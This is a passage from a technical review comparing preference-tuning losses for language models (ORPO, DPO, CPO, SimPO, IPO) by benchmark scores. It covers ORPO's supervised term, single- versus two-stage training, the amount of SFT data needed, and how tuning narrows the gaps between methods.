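Single-stage ORPO scored 9.3 points below the two-stage version and 8.6 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard errors are under one point. If removing the separate stage were a source of ORPO's benefits, the single-stage version should have at least matched the two-stage versions.

However, the separate stage did not produce the improvement by itself. A model that went through supervised training and then the full ORPO loss did slightly worse than one trained with that loss from the start. When Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the supervised term from the second stage, the score rose by 10.7 points. Some supervised training is still necessary, since even a small amount beforehand gave much better results than starting preference training from the raw base model.

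The size of the gap may depend on the settings tested. The experiments used values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for $\lambda$, the weight of ORPO's preference term, and the single-stage runs did best at 1.0. The best learning rate was also the highest of the three tested. A larger $\lambda$, which makes the supervised term relatively weaker, might have brought single-stage ORPO closer to the two-stage result.

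Gorbatovski and colleagues justify removing the supervised term by rewriting ORPO's preference term:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{o_w}{o_l}\Big)=-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)+\log\big[p_w(1-p_l)+p_l(1-p_w)\big]$$

The first part on the right is the supervised loss, so they think a second copy may be redundant. The equation is correct, but the last part also depends on $p_w$ and cancels much of the first. If the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses both start at 0.4 and fall to 0.1 and 0.01 respectively, the preference term drops from 0.69 to 0.09. A loss that contained a separate reward for imitation would not fall so much when the chosen response became less likely. Their experiment is a better reason than the algebra for removing the second copy.

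Meng and colleagues found that ORPO worked better when it started from a supervised model than from a base model, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found no such advantage for the full loss. The improvement in Meng and colleagues' study may have come from additional examples. Their supervised model had been trained on UltraChat, which the single-stage run would not have seen, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same data in both stages.

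The damage from the supervised term here is harder to reconcile with its large benefit in translation. A plausible explanation is that imitation alone works better in some settings than in others. Supervised training beat DPO on translation into English and on the mathematics problems in Pang and colleagues' experiments, and adding the supervised term to DPO helped in both. On UltraFeedback, supervised training alone reached only 6.7%, compared with 23.4% for DPO after SFT. The supervised term keeps pulling the model towards the responses it imitates, which may have prevented the preference term from improving on them.

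### How much supervised training is enough

Even where a single stage works, it may save little computation, because a developer can keep the separate supervised stage and skip most of its training. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, which has about 208,000 examples, before applying each preference method. With 5% to 10% of the data, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 examples, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with all of it.

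DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did better than the other methods when the first stage used only 1% to 5% of UltraChat. This could mean that a reference model helps when the starting model has had little training. But Gorbatovski and colleagues reused the settings that had worked best after training on the full data. The initial margins of a reference-free loss depend on the starting model, so the reference-free methods may have done worse because they needed new settings.

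### Comparisons after tuning

Meng and colleagues compared the methods starting from the same supervised checkpoints and tuned each method's settings. Each cell shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in percent.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after UltraChat | 8.4 / 1.3 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 9.8 / 6.9 | 14.7 / 7.0 | 21.5 / 16.6 |
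| Llama 3 8B after UltraChat | 6.2 / 3.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 10.8 / 5.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 22.0 / 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 / 12.6 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 23.8 / 22.6 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 / 22.3 | 40.3 / 32.6 | 28.9 / 28.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

DPO beat CPO and ORPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models, by between 0.4 and 11.8 points. SimPO, which like CPO and ORPO has no reference model, beat DPO in every case. The lack of a reference model therefore can't explain either result.

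CPO's best result, on Arena-Hard with Mistral Instruct, is probably due partly to response length. The Arena-Hard scores here are not corrected for length, and on AlpacaEval 2 the same CPO model beat DPO by 3.9 points before length correction but lost by 3.0 points after it.

SimPO without its target margin is a closer comparison for ORPO, since both use length-averaged likelihoods and no reference model. They differ mainly in ORPO's supervised term, although ORPO also uses odds and has no adjustable beta. Without the margin, SimPO scored 16.8% and 30.9% with the two Mistral models, while ORPO scored 14.7% and 24.5%. These results are consistent with Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that the supervised term limited ORPO's performance.

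CPO is closest to SimPO without length normalization, but comparisons between the two conflict. CPO scored lower with Mistral trained on UltraChat (9.8% against 11.9%) and higher with Mistral Instruct (23.8% against 19.1%). The supervised term may have prevented some of the repetitive text that the preference loss produced without length normalization.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar ordering of the methods when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch on pairs of its own answers. Before this training, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 22.92%.

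| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.95% | 37.36% | 1,989 |
| CPO | 31.89% | 34.92% | 2,155 |
| ORPO | 22.91% | 22.59% | 1,914 |
| SimPO | 47.96% | 41.17% | 1,730 |

ORPO did not change the win rate. It was designed for base models, and the model could learn little from imitating answers it had just written. The model trained with CPO again wrote the longest answers, and correcting for length widens its deficit to DPO from 2.4 to 6.1 points.

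Both comparisons come from teams proposing a new method, which gave them a reason to tune that method most carefully. Gorbatovski and colleagues had less at stake in the ranking and gave every method the same search over at least six values of beta and four learning rates. They removed the supervised term from ORPO and put a beta inside its sigmoid to scale the log odds ratio. With a beta of 0.5, a pair's weight falls to 0.05 when the odds ratio reaches about 360, compared with 19 when beta is 1. Tuning beta raised this version of ORPO by 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.

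After this search, the differences between methods with and without a reference model nearly disappeared. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback, scored 19.0% on Arena-Hard with DPO, 19.1% with IPO, 20.9% with the modified ORPO and 21.5% with SimPO, with confidence intervals of almost two points in each direction. The gaps were larger in Meng and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3 8B and the same two data sets, where SimPO led DPO by 7.5 points and ORPO with its supervised term trailed DPO by 5.1. On summaries of Reddit posts, all four methods won between 90.2% and 91.6% of comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found no consistent difference between odds ratios and ratios to a reference model on mathematics problems, using Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

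It did matter whether a loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, as these four do, or also scores each response by itself. With Llama 3.1 8B, four other losses that score each response by itself reached between 13.5% and 17.3% on Arena-Hard, below every loss that depends only on the gap. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B, but results were mixed with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Three of the four weaker losses keep the reference model, and all four directly reward a higher likelihood for the chosen response.

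Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that such losses keep updating the model on pairs it already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity it could have used for harder pairs. They present this as a hypothesis, supported by small controlled experiments. The same explanation could apply to a supervised term, which also keeps updating the model after it has separated the two responses.
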